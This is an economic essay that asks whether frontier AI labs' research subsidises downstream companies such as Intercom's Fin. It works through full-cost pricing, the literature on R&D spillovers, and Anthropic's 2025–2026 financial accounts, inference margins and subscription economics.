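# Whether frontier AI labs' research subsidises other companies' products

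## What would count as a subsidy

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop models at or near the best current capability. Thousands of downstream companies build products on models they did not develop from scratch. A common view is that the labs subsidise these companies, because the labs and their investors pay for research that everyone else uses cheaply. This may well be partly true, but people often mean quite different things by "subsidise", and some of what they describe is only a good purchase.

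### From lab to user

*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) describes the industry as a vertical chain. The owners of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks, are at the top. Downstream developers turn the models into applications, and the people and firms that use the applications are at the bottom.

Fin, an AI agent that answers customer-service questions for other businesses, is an ordinary example. When a shopper asks a web shop where a parcel is, Fin writes the reply. Salesforce (2026), which sells customer-management software, announced in June that it would buy the company that makes Fin, formerly Intercom and now also called Fin, for about $3.6 billion. The shop pays $0.99 per outcome, which usually means a conversation after which the shopper asks for no more help (Sher, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*).

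For most of Fin's life, the main language model writing its replies came from a frontier lab, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026). Fin first used versions of OpenAI's GPT and later Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0, so part of the shop's $0.99 went to the lab. In March 2026 Intercom moved Fin's English-language chats and emails to its own model, Apex. VentureBeat reports that Intercom built Apex by taking a model that another developer had released for download, which Intercom declined to name, and training it further on years of customer-service data. Apex costs roughly a fifth as much to run as a frontier model, and the shop still pays $0.99. Developing the underlying model cost money, but as Jamison and Yu point out, a company that builds on a downloadable model need not pay its developer anything, so its cost per use is just the cost of the computers.

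### A large fixed cost and a small cost per use

Before a model can answer its first question, its developer has to pay researchers, gather data, run experiments (many of which fail) and carry out the final training. This spending is a fixed cost because it doesn't grow with the number of questions the model later answers. Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, takes chip time and electricity for every request. The cost of serving one more request is the marginal cost. It is small by comparison, but *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) warns against treating it as zero. The paper also spreads the training cost over the number of deployments, so each deployment's share falls as deployments rise.

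Downstream companies usually buy inference through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on its owner's servers for a fee. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models two competing firms that buy from one provider this way and pay for another request each time a customer interacts with their product. Labs price requests in tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million tokens sent to the model and $30 per million tokens it writes. At those prices, a support conversation that sent 20,000 tokens and got back 1,000 would cost 13 cents. On the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, it would have cost 2.6 cents in June 2026 and about half a cent after OpenAI cut that model's price by 80% on July 30. Price lists don't show how much of these charges pays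 for chips and how much for research.

### Closed models, open weights and open source

People can use a closed model only through its owner's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training, and run the model on their own or rented machines. Companies often advertise open-weight models as "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also requires an open-source AI system to come with the complete code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

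Most releases include only the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore uses the term "open-weight" for most public models, and cites Meta's Llama models, which were released under a restrictive licence and without training code. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases analysed included the data recipe the Initiative asks for. Some releases are complete, such as that of a Swiss public consortium, which published the weights, data and training code of its national model.

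In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 model releases on 24 items about pretraining, the main stage of training on bulk text. For the 27 open-weight releases, developers disclosed the size of the training data in 23 cases and how they acquired it in five. None of the 27 came with the training code or enough detail to replicate the data. This last finding is partly circular, because the availability of code and data helped determine which releases were classed as open-weight. Download counts do not have that problem. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

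A company that downloads a model's weights gets the result of the research behind the model, but usually not the means to repeat it. It can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on data for a particular use, as Intercom did. It cannot rebuild the model from what it has, and the weights alone are not enough to develop the next one.

### The full-cost price

Suppose a lab spends R on research and training, sells Q units of use over the model's life, and pays c to serve each unit. It gets back everything it spent if each unit sells for

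**full-cost price = c + R/Q**

A subsidy is the part of that price that someone other than the buyer pays. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) derives the same condition from the supplier's side. In its model, a supplier trains a frontier model only if the price minus the marginal cost, multiplied by expected lifetime usage, covers the training cost. Dividing by usage and adding the marginal cost to both sides gives the formula above. R should include failed experiments and salaries as well as the cost of one training run.

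If R = $2 billion, Q = 1 billion units and c = $1, research adds $2 to the cost of each unit, so the full-cost price is $3. These numbers are illustrative, and a unit can be any fixed bundle of tokens.

| Price per unit | Lab's margin per unit | Customers pay towards research | Left for investors to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | –$0.20 | nothing | $2.2 billion |
| $2.00 | $1.00 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
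| $3.00 | $2.00 | $2 billion | nothing |

At $0.80 the lab loses money on every unit it sells. At $2 it earns a dollar on each sale and could accurately call its API profitable, but customers have covered only half the research. Investors or another of the company's businesses cover the rest. At $3 customers cover all of the research, so there is no subsidy. Buyers may still gain a lot at that price. A company that would have paid up to $10 is $7 better off, and nobody else has paid for its gain.

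If the lab releases the weights, a rival can download them, serve each unit for the same $1 and charge $1.10. The rival covers its own costs and makes ten cents per unit, but pays nothing towards R. A customer who compared its price with its running costs would find no subsidy. The lab, however, now has to compete with a price of $1.10. If half its billion units go to the rival, R/Q doubles and the lab's own full-cost price rises to $5.

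The lab has to guess Q when it sets its price. If it charges $3 and sells half a billion units, it loses $1 billion; if it sells two billion, it makes a $2 billion profit after paying for all the research. The same price can turn out to be a subsidy or profitable, and nobody knows which until the model is retired. Banerjee and Wang discount future usage, because a dollar received in three years is worth less than a dollar spent today. R therefore has to include a return for the investors who wait, and R/Q without that return sets the threshold too low.

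Another question is which customers should bear R when a lab sells one model in several ways. Utility regulators have long faced this problem. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, uses two tests for a cross-subsidy between services. A service receives a cross-subsidy if its revenue is less than its incremental cost, which is what the company would save by dropping it. A service pays one if its revenue exceeds its stand-alone cost, which is what it would cost to supply that service alone. The economist Gerald Faulhaber set out the idea in 1975, and in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* (2005) he complained that people had often misapplied the tests since.

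Suppose 600 million of the lab's billion units go through its own chat product and 400 million through its API. The lab would have trained the model for chat anyway, so the API customers add only $400 million to its costs, or $1 a unit. Serving them alone would have cost $2.4 billion, or $6 a unit. Any API price between $1 and $6 passes both tests. The lab could charge API customers $2 and chat users about $3.67, break even overall, and the regulator would find no cross-subsidy. The full-cost price splits R evenly across units, and by that measure chat users pay $1 towards every API unit. An even split is a convention, and other splits are reasonable. The choice affects how the bill is divided among customers, but not whether they have together paid for the research.

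### Three things people call a subsidy

In the press, "subsidy" mostly means a price below cost. In *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*, Tangermann (2026) describes years of nearly free access that hid what the technology costs, and expects labs to charge more. "Below cost" is ambiguous, since both $0.80 and $2 are below $3. A lab that charges $2 wants every customer it can get, whereas a lab that charges $0.80 has to ration use or raise the price. Tangermann's example looks like the $0.80 case. Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run OpenClaw, an agent tool that uses many tokens, on flat-rate plans and began billing that use by the token.

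Some figures in circulation compare prices and do not measure cost. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reports that the use available on a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost as much as $14,000 at API prices, a ratio of 70 to 1 between two OpenAI prices. OpenAI would avoid a loss on a subscriber who used that much only if serving the tokens cost it less than about 1.4% of the list price, so a loss on such subscribers is likely. The ratio gives no information about the average subscriber. List prices are also an unreliable measure of cost. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% five weeks after announcing the model, and a subsidy ratio based on that price would have fallen by the same proportion whether or not the cost of serving Luna had changed.

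A spillover, by contrast, is a benefit from one company's research that reaches others who do not pay that company for it. The rival that charges $1.10 benefits from one. A spillover can occur even when the lab is profitable. If the lab's own customers pay $3 and cover all of R, they have paid for the research that the rival uses, and the lab's investors have lost nothing.

In *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, Griliches (1998) argues that the literature mixes up two effects. One industry may buy research-heavy inputs from another for less than their full "quality" price, or its researchers may borrow ideas from the other's research. Griliches counts only borrowed ideas as true spillovers. If a seed company sells hybrid corn at marginal cost, measured farm productivity rises even though the farmers did no research, but this isn't a spillover because they only bought better seed. By that standard,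 Intercom bought an input when it paid Anthropic for Claude, and it benefits from a spillover when its researchers learn a training method from a lab's published paper. Downloaded model weights don't fit neatly into either category, because they are a finished product with a price of zero.

The remaining sense of "subsidy" is value to the buyer above the price. If a shop would otherwise pay an employee $5 to answer a question that Fin answers for $0.99, the shop gains $4.01. That gain exists whether or not the $0.99 covers everyone's costs, so it is not evidence of a subsidy. Most useful products give their buyers a gain like this.

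A cheap model does not necessarily enrich the company that buys it. In Banerjee and Wang's model, service firms and their cheaper competitors all buy from the same supplier, so any markup for training costs raises the firms' costs and prices in the same proportion and leaves their profit margins unchanged. If a lab undercharges all of them, competition should likewise pass the benefit on to their customers. But Fin's model became much cheaper to run while Fin's price stayed the same, so Intercom has so far kept the difference, out of which it has to pay a 60-person AI group. Intercom's competitors did not yet have their own models, and Intercom estimated in March that it had at least a year's head start.

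### How long it could go on

The three senses of subsidy also differ in how long they can last. A product that is a good bargain at a price covering its full cost needs no outside money, and it remains a bargain as long as it is worth more to buyers than its price. A price below full cost lasts only while somebody is willing to fund the gap. When they stop, the price has to rise towards c + R/Q, or the lab has to spend less on research.

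Open weights are more complicated, because a lab cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. The rival can go on selling the old model at $1.10 for as long as anyone wants it. But R recurs, because each new model needs new research. If labs kept the new weights to themselves, downstream companies would still have the old models for free, but those models would fall further behind. How much that would hurt the companies depends on the open–closed lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a capability that a closed model reached first. Intercom would be affected, because it told VentureBeat that it plans to switch base models over time, and it can do that cheaply only if somebody keeps releasing them.

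## How research benefits escape the company that pays

Companies that pay for research seldom keep all of its benefits. The rival that downloads a model and sells it for $1.10 is a recent example. Economists have studied why this happens for more than sixty years. They have also tried to measure how much of the benefit escapes, mostly in industries that have little to do with AI.

### Why information is hard to sell

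In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) treated research as the production of information and concluded that a competitive market would produce too little of it, partly because research is risky and partly because information is hard to sell. Copying costs very little, so the first buyer can reproduce the information and compete with the seller. Without legal protection, the owner's only option is to keep it in-house, where it may be less useful than elsewhere.

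Patents help only partly. Using knowledge tends to reveal it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Arrow gives the example of a metal discovered to resist high heat. A patent might make users of that metal pay, but a second inventor who hears the news and tests chemically related metals has also used the discovery, and no workable patent system would charge for that. An AI lab that releases a much better model has the same problem even if it publishes nothing, because its rivals now know that the improvement is possible.

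Buyers also can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay. Labs mostly avoid this problem by selling access to their models rather than the knowledge behind them. A customer can spend a few cents on an API, judge the answers, and learn very little about how the lab trained the model.

Arrow then set copying aside and supposed that the inventor could charge any royalty. Even then, some of the value of a large invention can go to buyers. To illustrate, suppose competing firms make a product for $60 and sell 40 units at that price, and each $1 off the price sells one more unit. An invention that cuts the cost to $50 lets the inventor charge a $10 royalty. The price stays at $60 and the inventor collects the whole gain, $400. If the invention cuts the cost to $10 instead, the most profitable royalty is $45, because a price of $55 brings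 in extra buyers. The inventor earns $2,025, and buyers gain about $213 from the lower price.

Selling at the new cost of $10 would produce a total gain of $3,250, about $1,000 more than the royalty allows. Arrow counted the difference as waste because he thought existing information should be free apart from the cost of passing it on. In the earlier example of a lab, a price of $1 per unit would get the most use out of the finished model, but it would take a price of $3 to pay for the research, so no single price does both. Arrow therefore thought that governments and nonprofits should fund some research, above all basic research, whose only use is as an input to more research. On this view, it can make sense for an outsider to pay.

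### Who ends up with the profit

Where imitation is easy, customers and imitators often earn more from an invention than the inventor does. Teece (1986), in *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, explained this partly by how well the law and the technology itself protect the invention. Patents work poorly for production processes, but a company can keep a process secret if the product doesn't reveal it. Secrecy works best for tacit knowledge, which people can pass on only by demonstration.

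The other factor is complementary assets, the things a company needs besides the invention to sell it, such as factories, distribution and repair services. Anyone can rent generic assets, but the owners of assets specialised to the invention can demand a large share of the profit. Teece's best-known case is EMI, a British company that pioneered the CT scanner. Hospitals needed training and servicing, which established American medical-equipment companies could provide more easily. EMI lost its lead in the United States within six years of entering the market and left the business soon after.

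Fin's history looks similar so far. A support agent needs a language model, but it also needs customers, connections to shops' order systems and records of past conversations. Intercom could replace the lab's model and kept the saving when it did, while a lab could not easily have replaced Intercom's customer-service data. Still, this is one company over less than a year, and the labs have complementary assets too, including computing capacity and popular chat products.

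### What it costs to learn from others

Arrow assumes that knowledge is cheap to pass on, but a company also has to understand it. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title term as a company's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. This ability comes mostly from what the company already knows, much as students who have mastered algebra find calculus easier. A company's own research and development (R&D) therefore both produces new results and helps it use other people's, as Cohen and Levinthal had already argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989). Hiring experts or buying another company is only a partial substitute, because much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the company's own products and routines. In a fast-moving field, a company that stops investing may fall too far behind to see which new results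 matter, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout.

In the standard account, a company does less research if rivals will benefit from it. But if a company must do its own research to use knowledge that leaks from others, those leaks also give it a reason to do more. The second effect is stronger where the knowledge is hard to learn and where a rival's progress does the company less harm.

To test this, Cohen and Levinthal combined a survey of R&D managers with research spending figures from 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers in 1975–77. They looked separately at four industries. In chemicals and electrical equipment, research spending was higher where companies had more trouble protecting their innovations, though the result fell just short of statistical significance under one of the methods. They did not regard this as a direct test of their theory, and they measured leakage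 using managers' own ratings.

Some downstream companies have to learn much more than others. A shop that uses Fin needs no knowledge of machine learning. Intercom needed a 60-person AI group and its own data to turn a free download into Apex, so it paid for part of what looks like a free benefit.

Companies can also use outside knowledge in place of their own research. Harhoff (1996), in *Strategic Spillovers and Incentives for Research and Development*, modelled a monopoly supplier that deliberately gives its customers knowledge so that they need to do less research. The supplier can't sell the knowledge, but it earns an indirect return on this spillover because the customers' products improve and their development costs fall.

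### When both sides invest too little

Benefits also run from the users of a technology back to its makers. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies*, studied technologies that many industries use, that keep improving, and that make research in those industries more productive. Their main example was semiconductors. Better chips made better hearing aids possible, and demand for those hearing aids gave chipmakers a reason to improve their chips.

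Labs and the companies that build on their models each consider only their own gain. Suppose a lab could improve a model for $100 million, and the improvement would be worth $80 million to the lab and $60 million to the companies that build on it. The lab won't make the improvement, even though the total benefit exceeds the cost. An application maker may likewise decline a worthwhile project because part of the benefit would go to the lab as extra sales. Changing the model's price doesn't solve this, because a higher price gives the lab more reason to improve the model but gives application makers less reason to build on it.

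When customer-service companies buy more from a lab, they help pay for a better model that law firms and hospitals can use too. Each industry would rather have the others pay for that improvement. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that innovation in general-purpose technologies tends to be too little and too late. If AI works this way, Fin's payments to OpenAI and Anthropic also helped, in a small way, to fund the models that other companies used.

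### Separating shared knowledge from lost sales

These benefits are hard to measure because a company's research can both give other companies ideas and take their customers. A study that looks only at the net effect could find almost nothing even if both effects are large. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates the two by measuring how similar companies are in technology and how much they compete for the same sales. This is possible because many pairs of companies are close in one respect and far apart in the other.

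They began with each company's patents, sorted into 426 technology classes. They then scored the closeness of each pair of companies from 0 to 1, based on how similarly the two companies' patents are spread over the classes. If one company has half its patents in chips and half in software, and another has all its patents in software, their closeness is about 0.71. If they share no classes, it is 0. A second score, calculated in the same way, measures how similarly the two companies' sales are spread over industries.

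They then built two weighted sums for each company, using every other company's accumulated research spending:

**technology pool = sum of (closeness in patents × other company's research stock)**

**rival pool = sum of (closeness in sales × other company's research stock)**

If the all-software company has a research stock of $10 billion, it adds about $7.1 billion to the first company's technology pool. It adds nothing to the rival pool if the two companies sell in different industries.

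The last step was to estimate how changes in the two pools relate to a company's market value, patents, productivity and own research. The 2013 study used 705 listed American companies, with data up to 2001. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise on 1,985 companies with data up to 2015. Their main estimates imply the following changes when a pool grows by 10%:

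| Outcome for the company | Technology pool 10% larger | Rival pool 10% larger |
|---|---|---|
| Market value, relative to its assets | +3.1% | –0.8% |
| Patents, weighted by citations | +2.7% | –0.8% |
| Productivity | +2.3% | no clear effect |
| Research spending, relative to sales | +1.2% | +0.5% |

Research by companies with similar technology raises a company's market value, while research by its competitors lowers it, as the theory predicts. The research row is also consistent with Cohen and Levinthal, since companies spend more on research when there is more outside knowledge to use.

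Companies with similar technology may prosper together for reasons other than each other's research, such as a surge in demand for everything that contains a chip. To address this, researchers looked at the changes in research spending that came from changes in federal and state tax credits, which are unrelated to demand for any product. In the Lucking and colleagues data, this cut the estimated effect of the technology pool on market value by about two-thirds, to roughly 1%. The effect on productivity, which matters more for calculating social returns, stayed as large as before.

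The social return to research counts the extra output of the company that does it and of companies close to it in technology, but not sales that move from one company to another. The private return counts the company's own extra output plus the sales it takes from rivals. Bloom and colleagues found that the social return was at least twice the private one. Lucking and colleagues put the social return at 58% and the private return at 14%, so another dollar of accumulated research adds about 58 cents a year to output, and the company that spent it gets about 14 cents.

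The estimated spillovers were about as large in the 2010s as in the 1980s, but during the digital boom of 1995–2004 the technology pool's effect on market value was about 48% larger than in the late 1980s. The boom's effect on productivity was much weaker, so investors' enthusiasm may explain part of that increase.

### Other estimates

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the social value of technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. This figure isn't directly comparable with Lucking and colleagues' estimate that the private return is about a quarter of the social one. Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk, while Lucking and colleagues included ordinary profits and the sales a company takes from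 its rivals. An innovator can therefore recover its costs with a reasonable return and still count as having kept nothing by Nordhaus's measure.

The economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated the social return to R&D from the growth of the whole economy and its total R&D spending. According to a summary by ITIF (2021), an American technology-policy think tank, they found that each dollar of R&D in the United States yields about $5 of social gains on average, after corrections for delays, learning on the job and improvements in health. Their method doesn't show who receives the gains. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* finds that recent estimates of the returns to government-funded research broadly match those for private research.

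Open-source software is the closest of these cases to a downloadable model, because anyone can copy it without paying. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024), in *The Value of Open Source Software*, estimated that it would cost $4.15 billion to hire programmers to write the most widely used open-source code once. If every company that uses the code had to write its own copy, it would cost $8.8 trillion, over 2,000 times as much. Users would not pay that much if the free code disappeared, because some company would write a replacement and sell it to the others. Multiplying the cost of training an AI model by the number of companies that downloaded it would overstate what they would otherwise pay for the same reason.

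### What carries over to AI

The Bloom and Lucking samples cover listed companies with patents, mostly manufacturers, and the latest data are from 2015. The 58% return is an average over these companies, and a frontier lab's could be much higher or lower. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller companies produce lower social returns because they work in technological niches. Labs might produce higher ones, since language models are not a niche technology. But labs also sell close substitutes, and in the same research business-stealing effects were strongest in pharmaceuticals, arguably because companies develop drugs that closely imitate existing ones. Several labs paying for similar training runs might show the same pattern. Patents are also a poor guide to who learns from whom in AI, because knowledge spreads through papers, downloads and job changes.

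Studies using quite different methods have found that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than those who paid for it. I expect this to hold for AI too, but we can't work out how large the share is for AI from averages for other industries.

 

A gap between social and private returns is also not a subsidy. In the earlier example, the lab that charges $3 a unit recovers all of its research costs. If each unit is worth $10 to its buyer, then after running costs the social gain is four and a half times what the lab collects. By Nordhaus's measure the lab has kept none of that gain, but nobody has subsidised the buyers. If the lab instead charged $0.80 for units worth $0.90, buyers would gain only ten cents a unit, and investors would pay for all of the research.

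## What model access costs and who pays the rest

Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess whether a real lab's prices were closer to the $0.80 in the earlier example or to the $3. Anthropic first published detailed accounts on October 26, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. It added its results for July to September a week later.

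### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's largest cost is compute, the computing capacity used to train and run its models. The operating result in the table is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, including research and salaries.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $1.163 billion | $2.334 billion | $0.50 | loss of at least $1.17 billion |
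| January–June 2026 | $16.286 billion | $8.945 billion | $1.82 | –$693 million |
| April–June 2026 alone | $11.555 billion | about $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$974 million |
| July–September 2026 | $16.956 billion | $9.863 billion | $1.72 | –$567 million |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent two dollars on compute for every dollar of revenue. Investors covered at least half of the compute bill, plus salaries and other costs. It is less clear whether customers paid anything towards research. If serving them cost at least the $1.163 billion they paid, they contributed nothing, like the buyers in the $0.80 example. If it cost $700 million, they contributed $463 million towards research and other costs, and investors paid the rest, as in the $2 example.

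The figures were very different a year later. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that researches private firms, puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion and the operating loss at $1.26 billion. Customers therefore paid about 96 cents of every dollar Anthropic spent, including on research. The loss includes a $2 billion third-quarter charge for matching employees' donations to charity, which is unrelated to the cost of Anthropic's models. Without that charge, revenue would have exceeded costs by about $740 million.

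Much larger losses have appeared in headlines. Anthropic's net loss for the same nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that came from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, the notes are worth more, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss, even though the company did not spend that money on serving customers or training models.

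Anthropic also publishes an adjusted profit, which leaves out the donations and the shares it gives employees as pay. On that basis its third-quarter margin was 15%, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But shares given to researchers in place of higher salaries are still a cost, which existing shareholders bear because they end up owning a smaller part of the company. The operating result includes that cost, so it is the better guide to who paid for research.

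According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Over five years, it therefore used about $10 billion of its investors' cash, less than it took in from customers in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The $10 billion understates what shareholders have contributed because it leaves out pay in shares.

### How much of the compute was research

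Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that Anthropic's compute figures include the cost of training new models as well as serving customers. For the same reason, Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to compute is not a gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sold. A ratio of 2 could mean that Anthropic spent nearly all of its compute budget on serving customers at a modest profit, or that it served them very cheaply and spent most of the budget on research.

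The share of compute used for research matters a great deal for 2025, because customers covered only part of the costs and that share determines which part. It matters much less for 2026, because when revenue covers nearly all costs, customers pay for nearly all of the research, whatever its share of the compute.

The inference margin is the share of the price left after paying for the computers that answer the request. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models the costs of chips and data centres, estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's inference margin had risen from 38% to more than 70%, and later put the margin on one model, Claude Opus 4.8, above 85%. *Anthropic backers eye $2 trillion valuation* (Buntz, 2026) reports both figures. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a June analyst note for the data company PitchBook, estimated the company's gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter.

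The accounts rule out some of these numbers for 2026. Anthropic's compute cost 48% of revenue in the second quarter, and serving customers can't have cost more than that, so the inference margin was at least 52%. Rolfes's lower figure was either too pessimistic or counted costs other than compute. The accounts can't be used to check the highest estimates in the same way. The table shows what different margins would imply for the first nine months of 2026, when Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute.

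| If the inference margin was | Serving customers cost | Compute left for research and training |
|---|---|---|
| 43% (the lowest possible) | $18.8 billion | nothing |
| 70% | $10.0 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 85% | $5.0 billion | $13.8 billion |

The first row can't be right, since Anthropic trained and released several models during the year. If SemiAnalysis is roughly right, research and training took about half to three-quarters of the compute. But SemiAnalysis works from estimated chip costs, and its forecasts are hard to check for accuracy. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) gave the firm's forecast for the third quarter. Anthropic then reported an operating loss of $567 million, or a profit of about $2.5 billion excluding share-based pay and donations.

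At the older 38% margin, serving customers in the first half of 2025 would have cost about $720 million. The remaining $440 million of revenue would have paid for just over a quarter of the other compute, before any salaries.

### Most research is not the final training run

Press reports of a model's training cost often cover only the final training run and leave out the experiments that came before it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and Ai2, a nonprofit that develops open models, both estimate that this earlier work takes up roughly 80% of the compute used to develop a model. Ai2's estimate comes from its work on Olmo 3.

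Counting only the final run in the earlier example would cut R from $2 billion to $400 million and the apparent full-cost price from $3 to $1.40. A lab that charged $1.40 would appear to have recovered its costs, while investors paid the other $1.6 billion. If Anthropic's margin was 70%, the same split would mean that about $7 billion of the nine months' compute went to experiments and about $1.8 billion to final runs.

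Ai2's figure comes from a nonprofit with a far smaller budget than Anthropic's, and a lab that spends billions may divide its compute differently. Still, any subsidy estimate based on the cost of a single run is probably much too low.

### Which customers pay for which model

Annual accounts compare this year's revenue with this year's costs, but research done this year mostly goes into models that customers will use next year. A lab can therefore make a loss even though its customers cover the full cost of every model they use. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion developing a model in 2025, and in 2026 the model earns $3 billion more than it costs to serve, three times what it cost to develop. If the lab also spends $4 billion on a successor in 2026, its accounts for that year show a $1 billion loss.

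Anthropic's position in 2026 was something like this, except that its revenue almost kept up. Its models also have short lives. Lorica notes that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. At a 70% inference margin, third-quarter revenue left about $11.9 billion after serving costs. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute for research and customers combined in the previous six months, although the company also had to pay for staff and sales.

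Anthropic's position is fragile because customers switch to newer models quickly, leaving each expensive generation only a few months to earn back its cost. Lorica argues that a lab that cut research to save money could give its competitors an advantage. Prices are also falling. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. If usage stops growing faster than prices fall, customers will pay for a smaller share of the next model.

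### OpenAI and the companies with other income

OpenAI's latest reported accounts, for 2025, show revenue far below costs, as Anthropic's did that year. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and its operating loss was $20.92 billion. Customers therefore paid about 38 cents of each dollar OpenAI spent. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was $2.5 billion, while its compute alone cost $4.4 billion.

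OpenAI's position may have changed as much as Anthropic's, which went from covering half of its compute bill to covering almost all of its costs in about a year. OpenAI is a private company and has reportedly put off its share sale until 2027, so it does not have to publish accounts like Anthropic's. It has plenty of money to cover losses, since the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, nearly six times its 2025 operating loss. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May.

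Google, Meta and Alibaba can pay for AI research with money from their other businesses. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and Alibaba earns much of its money from online shopping. Buntz puts the 2025 research and development budget of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at $61.1 billion, but that covers everything Alphabet develops, so outsiders can't use it to work out what Google's Gemini models cost.

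Such funding may not be a subsidy. If Google would have trained Gemini anyway to improve its search engine, companies that buy access through the API receive no cross-subsidy by the regulators' tests, as long as they pay more than it costs to serve them. If Google trained the model mainly to sell access and charged too little to recover its cost, Alphabet's shareholders would be paying the difference. In practice Gemini serves both purposes, so it falls somewhere between these two cases. The same is true of a model that Meta uses in its social networks or that Alibaba uses to attract cloud customers.

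Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, rent it computers, resell its models and compete with it. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud marketplaces. According to Buntz, Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by April and may add another $20 billion, while Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. When Anthropic spends Amazon's investment on Amazon's servers, Amazon gets the cash back as sales, so its stake costs it what it spends running the servers. Amazon is still funding research, but for less money than the size of its investment suggests.

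The marketplaces also complicate comparisons between labs. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 sales cost, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. A lab that recorded only the $80 would have the same profit but a lower ratio of revenue to compute.

### Flat-rate plans

Anthropic probably doesn't charge most of its pay-per-token customers less than it costs to serve them. Sacra reports that usage-based charges brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which is $7.5 billion more than Anthropic spent on all compute, including compute for research and subscribers. Cloud companies take a cut of the sales they handle, but they would have had to keep almost half of those sales for their cut to reach $7.5 billion. Some customers with large discounts may still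 pay less than it costs to serve them.

Subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly price for use up to a limit, and Claude's individual plans cost $20, $100 or $200. If Anthropic's inference margin at list prices is 70%, it spends more than $200 serving a subscriber on the $200 plan whose monthly use would cost more than about $667 at API prices.

Someone typing questions into a chat window would struggle to use that much. An agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, can do it easily because it may resend the files and the conversation to the model at every step. The API price of Claude Opus 5.5 is $4 per million tokens sent, so an agent that sent 100,000 tokens per step would reach $667 in fewer than 1,700 steps, or about 80 per working day over a month. That leaves out the model's replies, which cost extra, and the discount for repeated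 text, which can be large.

A subscription plan can make money despite a few heavy users if enough other subscribers use little. Suppose 100 people pay $200 each, and serving them costs the lab 30% of what their use would cost at API prices. If 95 of them use $200 worth and five use $5,000 worth, serving all 100 costs $13,200 and the lab keeps $6,800. If 15 of them are heavy users, serving the group costs $27,600 and the lab loses $7,600. The subscription price and the cost per token are the same in both cases, so whether the plan loses money depends on how many subscribers are heavy users, which comparisons like Morales's don't show.

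As agents became popular in 2026, labs started charging for more of this use by the token. The clearest example is Anthropic's decision to stop subscribers from running OpenClaw on flat-rate plans. This matters for downstream companies as well as subscribers, because OpenClaw had been running on tokens from its users' own subscriptions, and nobody was paying API prices for them. Anthropic now charges customers on its self-service enterprise plan $20 per seat each month, plus API rates for all usage, so heavy users pay for what they use. Individual subscribers can pay extra to go beyond their limits.

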